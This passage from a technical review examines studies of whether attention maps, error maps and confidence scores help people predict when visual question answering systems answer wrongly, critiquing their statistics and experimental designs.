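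People can do best with explanations they like less, as in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of text question answering, people performed best with explanations computed from a model's gradients, though they found these less helpful than explanations written by humans. The study suggests that people might have accepted more wrong answers if the gradient explanations had seemed more helpful.

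### Correct and incorrect explanations

Ray and colleagues also sorted games by how the independent workers rated the explanations. Players whose attention maps were rated correct won no more often than players without explanations, while players whose maps were rated incorrect won considerably less often. The pattern was the same when players saw both attention maps and related answers. But with related answers alone, players won substantially more often when the raters considered the answers mostly right.

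The raters marked an explanation "correct" if they thought it relevant and right for the image, question and answer. This measures plausibility, not faithfulness, so they may have marked some faithful maps as wrong.

Ray and colleagues think that a bad explanation can make a player reject a correct answer and lose the game. This may well happen, but their figures could look the same even if explanations had no effect, because bad maps tend to accompany wrong answers, and wrong answers make players lose more often. Suppose maps have no effect, and players win 80% of games when the answers are right and 40% when they are wrong. If the answers are right in 60% of games, the overall win rate is 64%. Now suppose the answers are right in 75% of games with good maps and only 40% of games with bad ones, a correlation close to the one Ray and colleagues measured. Players would then win 70% of games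 with good maps and 56% of games with bad maps. Bad maps would appear to lower the win rate by 8 points from the overall 64%, but wrong answers would account for the whole difference.

The same example makes the result for correct maps look worse. Games with correct maps did no better in the experiment, even though their better answers alone should have given them an advantage. If that isn't chance, the maps may have distracted players even when they looked right. The same group later studied why maps over the right region fail to help.

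The result most favorable to explanations came from games in which most of the system's answers were wrong. In these games, players who had at least one reasonably good explanation won significantly more often than players without explanations (p = 0.013). Ray and colleagues think the explanations helped players notice doubtful answers, so the players asked more questions and found a few answers they could trust.

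Here too, the two sets of games may have differed before the explanations had any effect. A game with a good explanation is more likely to contain at least one correct answer, while the comparison games include some in which every answer was wrong and no good explanation was possible. Players who ask more questions also have more chances to see a good explanation, and they may be more careful. For a fairer comparison, the system could have generated explanations afterward for the games played without them, and raters could have picked out the games in which players would have seen a good one.

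Ray and colleagues also sorted games by how similar the five images were, which was fixed before play and doesn't depend on the ratings. Without explanations, players won mainly when the images were easier to tell apart, but with explanations, the games they won were about as difficult as the games they lost. This fits the idea that explanations help most in hard games, but Ray and colleagues only suggest this, and they don't separate the results by type of explanation.

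Experimenters have to control which explanations people get to find out whether incorrect ones cause harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments that did this, with bird species, architectural styles and logic puzzles. In all three, people working with an AI did worse when the explanations were deliberately wrong. The harm in the bird experiment was greatest for non-experts, and people in the architecture experiment also did worse afterwards, when they worked alone. These results make Ray and colleagues' interpretation more believable, although the architecture and logic experiments used written explanations and none of the three tested attention maps in VQA.

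Baer and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see heatmaps that overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the graph that the AI had used. People had no visual intuition about the graphs to guide them. They did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even when the heatmaps were completely faithful to what the AI had used, only some participants predicted its decisions well.

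## Studies that report a benefit from attention maps

Two teams have reported that people predict a VQA system's errors better when they see explanations that include attention maps. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) reports a gain of 12.5 percentage points from a map and a written justification together. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), people who saw explanations were better at anticipating wrong answers. Neither result isolates the effect of the attention map, and the p-values in the 2020 paper overstate the strength of its evidence.

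### A map with a written justification

Park and colleagues' system has one part that answers the question and another that explains the answer. The answering part, a variant of the model that won the 2016 VQA competition, works in the usual way, with a 14 by 14 grid of weights and a list of 3,000 possible answers. The explaining part takes the image, the question and the chosen answer, computes a new set of weights over the image, and writes a sentence to justify the answer. For example, when asked whether a photographed meal was healthy, the system answered "no" and wrote that the meal was a hot dog with a lot of toppings. Its map highlighted the hot dog.

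The part of the system that explains the answer also produces the map that goes with the explanation. It does this after the system has chosen the answer, so the map doesn't show which regions the answer came from. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their explanations to one person's account of why someone else made a decision. They accept that an engineer debugging a system may need something else.

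The explaining part learned from about 31,500 human-written sentences, without any marked image regions. Even so, its maps matched human judgment better than the answering part's own weights did. In an earlier dataset, people had uncovered parts of a blurred image to answer a question. The rank correlation with the regions they uncovered was 0.40 for the explaining part, 0.22 for the answering part, and 0.26 for Lu and colleagues' model, whose maps the 2018 crowd workers saw. Park and colleagues' maps were therefore more relevant, in the sense of being closer to where people look.

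In the human test, people guessed whether the system had answered correctly. They saw the image, the question and the correct answer, but not the system's answer. The system was right on half of the items, so someone who always guessed "correct" would score 50%. Park and colleagues ran the same test on a second task, in which the system names the activity in a photograph, such as mowing a lawn.

| Explanation | Accuracy, VQA | Accuracy, activities |
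|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Text only | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Text and map, system trained on image captions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Text and map, system trained on explanations | 70.0% | 80.5% |

No condition had a map alone. The closest comparison is between text only and the full system, which differ by 8.5 points on VQA. But the text-only explanations came from a different system, which had no attention map to guide its writing. Judges rated its sentences at least as good as a human's in 40.1% of cases, compared with 45.1% for the full system, so the full system's better text may account for some of the 8.5 points.

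Results from the system trained on captions hint that the map itself helped. Its sentences scored the lowest of the three, at 34.5%, yet people did five points better on VQA with this system than with text alone, perhaps because it also included a map. But on activities, they did four points worse.

Both differences could easily be due to chance. Park and colleagues don't give the number of participants or a significance test, but every accuracy in the table is a multiple of half a percentage point, which is what 200 guesses per condition would produce. With 200 independent guesses per condition, the 8.5-point difference would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The 12.5-point gain over no explanation would have a similar margin, so it is probably real.

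A more basic problem is that the sentence can reveal the system's answer. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a man looks happy, and the correct answer is "no". The system answered "yes" and cited his smile. Anyone who reads that sentence and knows the correct answer can tell that the system was wrong, without understanding anything about how it works. Errors about activities are even easier to spot. When the photograph showed someone painting a room, the sentence mentioned a vacuum cleaner. Revealing the answer in this way probably explains much of the 29-point gain on activities.

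The map can also reveal the system's answer, because the system uses that answer to compute it. But the simplest aid in this test would have been the answer itself, which would have let people who knew the correct answer score close to 100%. A good score with explanations therefore doesn't show that explanations would help people who have to rely on the system because they don't know the correct answer.

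### Predicting errors with feedback after every question

In the study by Alipour and colleagues, participants didn't know the correct answer in advance, although they could often work it out from the image. They saw an image and a question, predicted whether the system would be right, and said how confident they were. Then they saw the correct answer, the system's five most likely answers with their probabilities, and its overall confidence. They got this feedback throughout the session, while workers in the 2018 study got feedback only during practice.

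The experimenters left out yes/no and counting questions and randomly chose 3,969 image-question pairs. Because the question kept changing, participants couldn't do well just by learning the system's usual answer to one question.

The 90 participants were in six groups of 15. A control group saw no explanations. The other groups saw one of the following:

- an attention map
- an attention map that they could redraw
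- a map that outlined whole objects
- labeled boxes around objects, a diagram of how the objects were related, and a sentence
- all of these

They alternated between five questions with explanations and five without.

Some of these explanations don't describe how the system reached its answer. The object maps relied on a second image-recognition network, which the system did not use to answer. The boxes, diagrams and sentences showed participants labels and descriptions that people had written for the images, and the system's attention weights only determined which ones appeared.

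All five explanation groups were more accurate overall than the control group (p = 0.0001). The gain was clearest when the system's answer was wrong (p < 0.0001). When the system was right, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.061), but it seems to have favored the control group. Alipour's (2022) dissertation, *Attention-based and Causal Explanations in Computer Vision*, says that the explanation groups didn't reach the control group's accuracy on those questions.

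Higher accuracy on wrong answers and lower accuracy on right ones could simply mean that explanations made people more suspicious. If the system gets 65 of 100 questions right, and people go from predicting "correct" 80% of the time to 70%, whether or not the answer is right, their accuracy on wrong answers rises from 20% to 30%, but their total number of accurate predictions falls from 59 to 56.

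However, Alipour and colleagues report that the total rose. In a later study, what appears to be the same model answered between 64% and 81% of questions correctly, depending on their type and excluding counting questions. If it did about as well here, more suspicion alone would have lowered the total, so the explanations would have had to help people tell some wrong answers from right ones. This is the most favorable reading of the result, and a reasonable one.

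The control group also had much more practice, which should have favored it. Everyone worked for up to an hour, but the other groups spent part of that time rating explanations, so they averaged between 56 and 122 questions each while the controls averaged 275. Alipour adds that the explanation groups were also ahead in the early trials, when nobody had much practice.

But the control participants also worked faster. They averaged at most 13 seconds per question, including the time to read the feedback, while people with attention maps may have spent up to 30. The explanation groups also had to rate each explanation before making a prediction, which probably made them look at the image more carefully, and some of the gain could have come from this extra care. The experimenters could have tested this with a group that rated maps from unrelated images.

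### How much evidence 10,513 trials provide

Alipour and colleagues used a chi-squared test that treats each trial as separate evidence, as if 10,513 people had each made one prediction. But trials from the same person are not independent. Someone who is good at the task will tend to do well throughout, so another trial from that person adds less information than a trial from someone new. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

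$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two trials from the same person.

If $\rho$ is only 0.02 and average accuracy is 60%, people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, which would be quite ordinary. With 275 trials per person, this $\rho$ gives a divisor of about 6.5, so the control group's 4,124 trials carry about as much information as 640 independent ones.

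| Group | Trials | Trials per person | Equivalent independent trials, if ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4,124 | 275 | 640 |
| Attention map | 1,826 | 122 | 530 |
| Redrawn attention map | 1,021 | 68 | 440 |
| Boxes, diagram and sentence | 1,261 | 84 | 470 |
| Object map | 1,435 | 96 | 500 |
| All explanations | 846 | 56 | 400 |

On this assumption, the whole experiment is equivalent to about 3,000 independent trials. If the test compared the control group's trials with everyone else's, a p-value of 0.0001 corresponds to an overall gain of about 4 percentage points. After the correction, the p-value for the same gain is about 0.08, or about 0.24 if $\rho$ is 0.05.

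The result for wrong answers may be more reliable, since "p < 0.0001" could describe a much larger effect. But the correlation within each participant's results is probably higher on those trials, because people differ in how much they trust the system. Someone who nearly always predicts "correct" will mispredict nearly every wrong answer. If the system was wrong on 40% of questions and $\rho$ was 0.1 for those trials, the control group's results on them would be only as informative as about 140 independent trials. Comparing participants' individual averages, 15 from the control group and 75 from the others, would avoid the problem.

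The evidence about ordinary attention maps is even weaker, because only one of the five explanation groups saw them alone. With $\rho$ at 0.02, the true difference between that group and the control group would have to be about 8 points for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Alipour thinks the object maps helped most.

### Redrawn maps, combined explanations and helpfulness ratings

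People who saw every kind of explanation were no more accurate than people in the other explanation groups. In interviews, some said there was too much information or the explanations conflicted. This group also had the least practice, with 56 trials per person, so the result doesn't show that combining explanations is harmful in itself.

Participants who could redraw the attention map made two predictions for each question that came with an explanation. They first used the system's own map to predict whether it would be right, and then saw its answer. Next they drew a new map on the image, trying to correct the answer if it was wrong or change it if it was right. The system multiplied its image features by the drawn map, strengthening those in the highlighted regions and weakening the rest, and answered again. In a talk about the study, Alipour and colleagues gave the example of a user who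 highlights part of an image for the question "What covers the ground?" and gets the answer "snow".

Redrawing the map should be a good way to learn whether attention matters. If someone moves the weight from a hydrant to a wall and the system still answers "red", the map probably wasn't the reason for the answer. Participants got better at predicting the system's second answers. They were also more confident in their first predictions than the other explanation groups, but their average accuracy was lower. Alipour and colleagues suggest this is because a drawn map changes only how the system uses the image, not how it uses the question. If a system answers "no" to "Is it raining?" because of the wording, people won't learn much by redrawing the map. Making people more confident without making them more accurate could worsen over-reliance.

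Alipour's dissertation also describes an experiment that showed people how the system's answer changed after part of an image was removed. The experimenters used attention weights or human annotations to choose the region, then filled the gap with a generated background. People who saw these examples were better at predicting when an answer would change than people who saw random examples. Real photographs that differed in a similar way worked best. Unlike an attention map, these examples show how changing a region affects the answer.

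The helpfulness ratings show how explanations can mislead. When the system was right, people predicted more accurately with explanations that they had rated as more helpful. When it was wrong, they predicted less accurately with those explanations. (The caption of the relevant graph labels the two cases the other way round, but the paper's conclusion agrees with its main text.)

A simple explanation is that people rate a map as helpful when it looks sensible, and then predict that the system will be right. They would be mistaken whenever the map highlights the right part of the image but the system's answer is wrong. This could also explain why explanations helped overall when the system answered wrongly, even though the highly rated ones did harm. The benefit would have come from bad-looking maps that made people doubt the system.

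### Ranking what a system is good at

Later in 2020, Alipour, Ray and colleagues tested whether attention maps help people learn which kinds of question a system handles well, in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*. They used two models, the older of which has the same design as the model in the first study. The newer one also uses features of detected objects and a Transformer, and it averages 12 sets of weights into a smooth 7 by 7 map. Both models were best at questions about actions, followed by attributes such as color, then objects, then counting.

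Each model had two groups of ten people, one with attention maps and one without. Each person saw 25 blocks of four questions, with one question of each type per block. Everyone saw the model's top five answers, their probabilities and the model's confidence. People in the map groups saw the attention map first and rated how helpful it was. After each block, people ranked the four questions by how well the model had done, and the experimenters measured how closely this ranking matched the true order of the question types.

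| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on actions | 81.21% | 88.35% |
| Accuracy on attributes | 70.83% | 86.63% |
| Accuracy on objects | 64.46% | 71.84% |
| Accuracy on counting | 45.78% | 60.14% |
| Final correlation without maps | 0.757 | 0.611 |
| Final correlation with maps | 0.805 | 0.921 |
| Reported p-value | 0.07 | 0.000000037 |

People with maps also seemed to learn faster. Alipour and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's progress. For the older model, the curve's steepest rise was 0.077 per block with maps and 0.011 without. For the newer model, it was 0.047 with maps and 0.025 without.

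The models' maps may have looked worse on the questions that the models handled worst, which could have made the maps helpful. People rated 17% of the older model's maps for counting questions as unhelpful, compared with 8% of those for questions about actions. For the newer model, the figures were 7% and 3%. People gave these ratings before they saw the answers, so the answers could not have influenced them.

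But a ranking of four items is a coarse measure. The usual rank correlation for four items is

$$1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{10}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's place in the person's ranking and its true place. Someone who swaps two neighboring items has two differences of 1, so the score falls from 1 to 0.8. The older model's gain of 0.048 is about a quarter of one such swap. The newer model's gain of 0.31 is about one and a half swaps.

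The newer model's accuracies on actions and attributes differ by only 1.7 points, which is less than half a question over the 25 questions of each type that a person saw. It was therefore almost impossible to learn by watching which of the two types the model handled better. Someone who knew the rest of the order and guessed between these two would average 0.9, so the map group's score of 0.921 is about as high as anyone could expect from observation.

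The baselines are also quite different. People without maps reached 0.757 with the older model and 0.611 with the newer one, although the true order was the same. The newer model's accuracies are closer together at the top, which may have made its order harder to learn. The group had only ten people, so it may also have scored low by chance. If it had also reached 0.757, the gain from the newer model's maps would have been 0.164, about half the reported figure.

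The tiny p-value for the newer model is hard to reconcile with groups of ten. It would require the two groups' averages to be about four standard deviations apart. With a gap of 0.31, the standard deviation within each group would have to be only about 0.08, less than half of one swap. The test more likely treated repeated rankings from the same people as independent, the same problem as in the first study.

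A gap of 0.31 could still be significant in a proper test. If people's final scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the p-value would be about 0.01 for the newer model and about 0.7 for the older one. The newer model's maps may well have helped, but only the map groups had to stop and rate something before they saw each answer, which may also have helped. Alipour also warns that people may take a smooth map as a sign of competence and a scattered one as a sign of incompetence, regardless of the model's actual ability.

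### Differences from the tasks with null results

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no benefit from maps when each worker saw the same question 100 times. In Alipour and colleagues' first study, the question changed every time, so a map could help more. People also found out the system's answer after every prediction, so they could learn, for example, that it was often wrong when its map was scattered. If maps contain only a weak signal about errors, people would be most likely to notice it under these conditions. A small gain in this study is consistent with the earlier null result, which could not rule out a gain of 4 points.

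The ranking task is easier than correctness prediction. People had already seen the model's answers and could check many of them against the image, so they only had to keep track of which types of question the model answered badly. Knowing that a model is worse at counting than at recognizing actions helps people decide whether to ask it to count at all, but it doesn't help them much in judging whether a particular count is right.

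Several of the same researchers later tested whether attention maps alone help people predict if a system will answer correctly. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA Models*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) report that people did no better with the maps than without them.

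## Why a map over the right region misleads: the 2021 error-map study

An attention map can help someone predict errors only if it looks different when the system is wrong. Testing this requires a record of which part of the image matters for each question. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) made one in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* by having crowd workers uncover the parts of an image that a person needs to see to answer the question.

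### How people's maps compare with models' maps

Workers started with a blurred image and a question, and sharpened parts of the image by rubbing the mouse over them. Das and colleagues tried three versions of this task. When workers had to find the answer themselves, they often stopped too soon. A worker counting the players in a picture might sharpen two, answer "2", and never uncover the third. In another version, workers knew the correct answer and sharpened only as much as someone else would need to answer. In the last version, they also saw the original sharp image, which made it hard to imagine what a person without it would need.

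Other workers then tried to answer the questions from the partly sharpened images. They got 78.7% right when the person sharpening the image knew the answer but hadn't seen the sharp original, 75.2% when that person had to find the answer, and 71.2% when that person had seen the original. People got 80.0% right with fully sharp images, so the first method lost very little accuracy. Das and colleagues used it to collect maps for nearly 60,000 questions from about 800 workers. These "human attention maps" record what a person who knows the answer thinks is enough to find it, not where anyone's eyes moved.

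To compare a human map with a model's map, Das and colleagues shrank both to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the 196 cells in each by weight, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Map compared with a human map | All questions | Questions whose human map isn't central |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention model (Yang and colleagues, 2015) | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention model, whole-question level (Lu and colleagues, 2016) | 0.264 | 0.114 |
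| Prediction of where people look with no question to answer | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map for the same question | 0.623 | – |

The models matched the human maps less closely than a program that ignored the question. That program had an advantage because interesting objects tend to be in the middle of a photograph, and people tend to ask about those objects. Even a map that just highlights the center has a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps. When Das and colleagues removed every question whose human map resembled the central one, the program's score fell below zero, while Lu and colleagues' model kept a small positive score. The model's attention therefore depended on the question in a way that slightly resembled people's, but most of its apparent agreement with them came from the center of the image.

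Lu and colleagues' model was also the more accurate of the two, and Das and colleagues suggest that models' attention may become more human-like as the models improve. Two models are too few to establish a trend. But a person deciding whether to trust one answer needs to know whether a given model's attention is more human-like when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Right and wrong answers get similar maps

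In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues scored each attention map's relevance by its rank correlation with the human map for the same question. Relevance for their system's ordinary attention maps averaged 0.32 when the system answered correctly and 0.31 when it answered incorrectly.

People expected a correct answer when the map covered the relevant region. But they predicted whether the answer would be correct with 57.18% accuracy without maps and 56.87% with them.

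A gap of 0.01 is tiny compared with the variation between individual maps. Das and colleagues' standard errors imply that relevance had a standard deviation of about 0.15 across maps. If relevance varies this much in Ray and colleagues' data and follows a bell curve, and half of the answers are right, then someone who knew every map's exact relevance and the best cut-off would correctly predict whether an answer was right only 51% of the time. People without maps did better than that, presumably by looking at the image and judging how hard the question was.

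Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is right, given that the map covers the right region:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{covers}) = \frac{P(\text{covers} \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(\text{covers} \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right}) + P(\text{covers} \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose the system gets 60 of 100 answers right, and its map covers the right region in 70% of cases whether the answer is right or wrong. The map then covers the right region for 42 right answers and 28 wrong ones. So 42 of those 70 answers, or 60%, are right, which is what the viewer would have estimated without the map.

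Now suppose the map covers the right region for 80% of the 60 right answers and 40% of the 40 wrong ones. That gives 48 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so an answer whose map covers the right region has a 75% chance of being right. When the map misses the region, 12 answers are right and 24 are wrong, so the chance is 33%. A viewer who trusts the system only when the map covers the right region would predict correctly 72 times out of 100, compared with 60 for someone who always expects a right answer.

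The same strategy hurts if the map is uninformative. With 70% coverage for both right and wrong answers, the viewer would correctly accept 42 right answers and correctly reject 12 wrong ones, for a total of 54 correct predictions. That is six fewer than if they had ignored the map. They would also accept 28 of the 40 wrong answers, each with a map that seemed to support it.

The assumed 70% coverage for wrong answers is not extreme. "Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering" (2015) sorted its model's errors by hand and found attention on the right region in about two thirds of the real errors.

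### How viewers interpret a map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start by expecting an AI to answer as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn for each possible answer, and shift toward the answer whose imagined map is most similar. This is also Bayes' rule, but the likelihoods come from the viewer's own expectations instead of the system's track record. The likelihood of seeing map $e$ if the AI chose answer $c$ is

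$$p(e \mid c) = \lambda\, e^{-\lambda(1 - \text{sim})}$$

where the second $e$ is the mathematical constant, sim is the similarity between the displayed map and the one people draw for $c$, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the likelihood drops as the two maps diverge.

The researchers tested this theory with an image classifier, a program that gives each photograph a single label. People guessed which of two labels it had chosen for each of 89 photographs. One group of 41 saw no maps, another group of 46 saw saliency maps, and separate groups drew the regions they associated with each label. Without maps, people expected the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier was right on only 30 of the photographs. With maps, people were about 14 percentage points better at guessing the classifier's choice when it was wrong, and about 3 points worse when it was right. The theory's predictions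 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's performance on each image. Some of that agreement comes from people's starting expectations, which the researchers measured in the group without maps and then used as an input to the theory.

The maps helped in that experiment because a mistaken label often belongs to a different object. In one photograph, people who saw no map favored "toaster", but the map led them to the classifier's actual choice, "quill". When a VQA system gets a hydrant's color wrong, the map gives no such clue. A person would draw the same map for "red" as for "yellow", since both cover the hydrant. The two likelihoods are therefore equal, and the map doesn't change the viewer's initial expectation that the system will answer with the color they see.

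This would explain why maps might work for one kind of error but not another. If a system answered "red" because of a wall in the background, its map would look wrong to nearly everyone, but if it attended to the hydrant and got the color wrong, its map would look fine.

### Maps trained to resemble people's

A designer could respond to low relevance scores by training a system to produce more human-like maps. Ray and colleagues did this with an additional network, which they call a justifying module. Its maps had an average relevance of 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones. Both scores are close to the 0.623 that Das and colleagues measured between two people, so the maps should look sensible whether the answer is right or wrong. *Attention and Error Map Visualization*, the team's web page of 100 randomly chosen test items, notes that the maps are almost always relevant and centered,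 even for wrong answers, because of how the team trained them.

Ray and colleagues compared these maps with those from a single attention head, which is one of several units in a Transformer that each compute their own set of attention weights. The best single head had an average relevance of only 0.35 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones, so its maps look much less like people's. Yet its gap of 0.04 is slightly larger than the trained maps' gap of 0.03. For example, when the system was asked the color of a white table, it answered "brown", and this head highlighted the food instead of the table. A map trained to resemble people's would tend to highlight the table, so users would not see this sign of a mistake.

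To put a number on this, Ray and colleagues use a helpfulness score, which comes from a z-test of the difference in relevance between right and wrong answers. The standard form of the test is

$$z = \frac{\bar r_{\text{right}} - \bar r_{\text{wrong}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_{\text{right}}^2}{n_{\text{right}}} + \dfrac{s_{\text{wrong}}^2}{n_{\text{wrong}}}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is average relevance, $s$ is its standard deviation and $n$ is the number of answers. With 500 right answers, 500 wrong ones and a standard deviation of 0.15, a gap of 0.01 gives a score of about 1.1, a gap of 0.03 gives 3.2 and a gap of 0.04 gives 4.2.

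This is a better target than relevance alone, because a map that always looks sensible does not score well. But a z-score measures how sure one can be that a gap exists, and for the same gap it doubles when the number of answers quadruples. With enough data, a gap too small for any viewer to notice would get a high score. Under the same assumptions as before, someone who could judge relevance perfectly would correctly predict whether an answer was right 55% of the time with the best head and 54% with the trained maps, so neither is much use.

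It is also unclear which of the two has the higher helpfulness score, because two tables in the paper give their scores the opposite way round. The average relevance figures favor the best head, but the score also depends on how much relevance varies within each set of maps, so the averages alone can't show which score is higher. It is more certain that training raised relevance by more than 0.2 for both right and wrong answers, and left the gap between them almost as small as before.

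Users may well prefer the more human-like maps. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, the study of text question answering, higher ratings for helpfulness, satisfaction and trust went with worse performance. A team that chose maps by asking users which they liked could end up with the trained maps and would probably not notice the worse performance.

### How an error map is made

Ray and colleagues' remedy was to add a second heatmap, which they call an error map. It is supposed to highlight the parts of the image that the system is likely to get wrong. They made it as follows:

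1. Record whether the VQA system is right or wrong on questions with known answers.
2. Train a second network to predict when the system will fail.
3. For a new question, apply Grad-CAM to the second network's failure score instead of to the score of an answer.
4. Show the resulting heatmap together with an attention map.

Suppose one feature map responds to glare, and glare raises the failure score, so the map's average gradient is 0.5. If a cell on the shiny part of a hydrant has a glare value of 3, it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the error map, while a cell without glare contributes nothing. The attention map and the error map would both cover the hydrant, which would suggest that the system attended to the right region but may have misread what was there.

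*Attention and Error Map Visualization* explains how to read an attention map alongside an error map. The answer is probably right if attention is on the relevant region and the error map is weak or highlights something else. It is probably wrong if the error map strongly covers the region the system attended to. Attention on an irrelevant region also suggests a wrong answer. When asked which way a giraffe was facing, the system answered correctly, and the error map covered the relevant region but was weaker than the attention maps. When asked who uses a bathroom, the system answered "people" instead of the reference answer, "patient", and the error map was strong.

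The name "error map" can be misleading because Grad-CAM shows, at best, which image features raised the second network's failure score, and these may not be the features that caused the VQA system's mistake. If the second network has learned that the VQA system usually gets questions about clocks wrong, its map may highlight a clock even when the wording of the question caused the mistake.

### What users gained

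Ray and colleagues divided users into four groups. One group saw no maps, and another saw the ordinary attention maps. Error maps always appeared beside an attention map. Users who saw both kinds of map predicted whether the system was correct with about 60% accuracy. *Generating Error Maps and Evaluating Attention and Error Maps*, a page from the explainable-AI toolkit XAITK, which includes the method, reports a gain from 57% to 60% and says there is plenty of room for improvement.

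The gain was larger for wrong answers, where the best group scored 60.42% against a baseline of 49.31%. This is encouraging because the error maps were meant to clarify these cases.

These user study results are hard to match to the abstract, which says that the new explanations improve users' understanding of the system's correctness by "an expected 30%". The overall gain is about 3 percentage points, or 5% of the baseline, and the gain on wrong answers is about 11 points, or 23% of the baseline.

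The groups also saw different mixtures of right and wrong answers. The reported accuracies imply that about 54% of answers were right in the groups with no maps or ordinary maps, but only 47 to 50% in the two groups with error maps. Someone who always guessed "correct" would therefore have scored at least four points lower with error maps, so the raw comparison may understate their benefit.

Separating right from wrong answers removes this problem. If baseline users scored about 57% overall and 49.31% on wrong answers, they must have scored about 64% on right ones. The same calculation gives about 60% on right answers for the best group, which saw error maps. That group therefore scored about 4 points lower than the baseline on right answers and 11 points higher on wrong ones. General suspicion explains some of this change but not all of it, because the group was also somewhat better at telling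 right answers from wrong ones. Baseline users accepted 64% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, a difference of 13 points, while the best group accepted about 60% and 40%, a difference of 20. The drop from 51% to 40% means that over-reliance fell by about a fifth.

The overall gain could more easily be due to chance than the gain on wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 57% to 60%, each group would need to make about 4,200 independent predictions, and more if each person makes many of them. Detecting an 11-point improvement on wrong answers would take only about 300 predictions on those answers in each group.

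Ray and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.97 between their helpfulness scores and users' accuracy. That figure comes from only four groups of users, and so few points can easily fall close to a line. If the correlation held generally, designers could test new maps without recruiting people. XAITK recommends the score for quick development but still calls users' accuracy the gold standard.

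The score also seems somewhat circular as XAITK describes it, citing the study under an earlier title. In that description, an attention map gets credit for covering the human-marked region when the system is right and error-prone regions when it is wrong. The failure predictor determines which regions count as error-prone, so an attention map could score well by matching the predictor's output, whether or not people can use the map.

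### Whether a plain warning would do as well

The failure predictor was right about 70% of the time, while users who saw maps based on it were right about 60% of the time. Users would have scored about ten points higher on average by simply repeating the predictor's output, so some useful information was lost in turning the prediction into a heatmap. Because no group saw the prediction on its own, the experiment can't show whether the heatmap added anything to it.

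One of Ray and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the prediction of whether the system will succeed matters more than the picture. The highest helpfulness score in the paper, 14.51, went to a contrived map that encodes only this prediction. A designer could make such a map by highlighting the relevant region when the predictor predicts success and an empty corner when it predicts failure. This is very close to Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical text system, which highlights content words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong. Both kinds of highlighting would help people without explaining anything about how the system works, so a high helpfulness score doesn't show that a map is an explanation.

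The 100 items in *Attention and Error Map Visualization* include the system's answers and the predictor's verdicts, so it is possible to check how the predictor behaves. Counting an answer as right only if it exactly matches the reference answer gives these results:

| Kind of question | Items | Wrong answers | Predicted failures | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 41 | 12 | 0 | 29 |
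| Color | 14 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Other | 45 | 26 | 22 | 37 |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 36 | 74 |

The predictor predicted failure on every color question and on none of the ordinary yes/no questions, so it missed all 12 wrong yes/no answers. Anyone could have made the same predictions for these 55 questions without looking at the image. (One of the eight "wrong" color answers was "black and white", where the reference was "black white".) It did much better on the other questions, getting 37 of 45 right, so it had evidently learned more than these two patterns. But because it made the same prediction for every color question, a heatmap of the hydrant could add little to a sentence such as "this system is often wrong about colors".

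On that page, the team multiplied each error map by the predicted probability of failure, to make it easier to read. The error map is therefore bright when the predictor expects a mistake and faint when it doesn't. A viewer could do well by judging the overall brightness and paying no attention to where the bright parts are. (The team notes that the maps in the paper look slightly different.)

A plain warning can't be more reliable than the information it is based on, which may be why the confidence bars in the 2018 experiment didn't help. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had trained a more accurate predictor, but they never showed people its predictions.

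He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, did show people a score of this kind. Participants saw a question, a vision-language model's answer and its written explanation, but not the image, and decided whether the answer was correct. Some also saw the score, as a percentage. To calculate it, other models checked the explanation's claims against the image and estimated how well the explanation ruled out alternative answers. On one of the two datasets, the best version of the score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over the explanation alone and cut over-reliance by 15.4 points. Random percentages did worse than the real scores, so people weren't just responding to seeing a number.

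He and colleagues then showed people the same scores under different labels. People did about equally well whether the screen presented the score as a property of the explanation or just as "AI confidence". The label hardly mattered as long as the score carried information about whether the answer was right. A score is well calibrated if answers scored at 70% are right about 70% of the time. Better-calibrated scores also tended to help more, but this comparison covered only about four scores.

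Each condition had 30 people and 300 judgments per dataset, so the 11.1-point gain has a margin of error of at least 8 points. The analysis by He and colleagues also left out "unsure" responses, which could affect the size of the gain. Their participants had no image to check, so they probably needed the score more than Ray and colleagues' users did. With those reservations, the result shows that a score alone from a second model can improve people's judgment at least as much as the error maps did.

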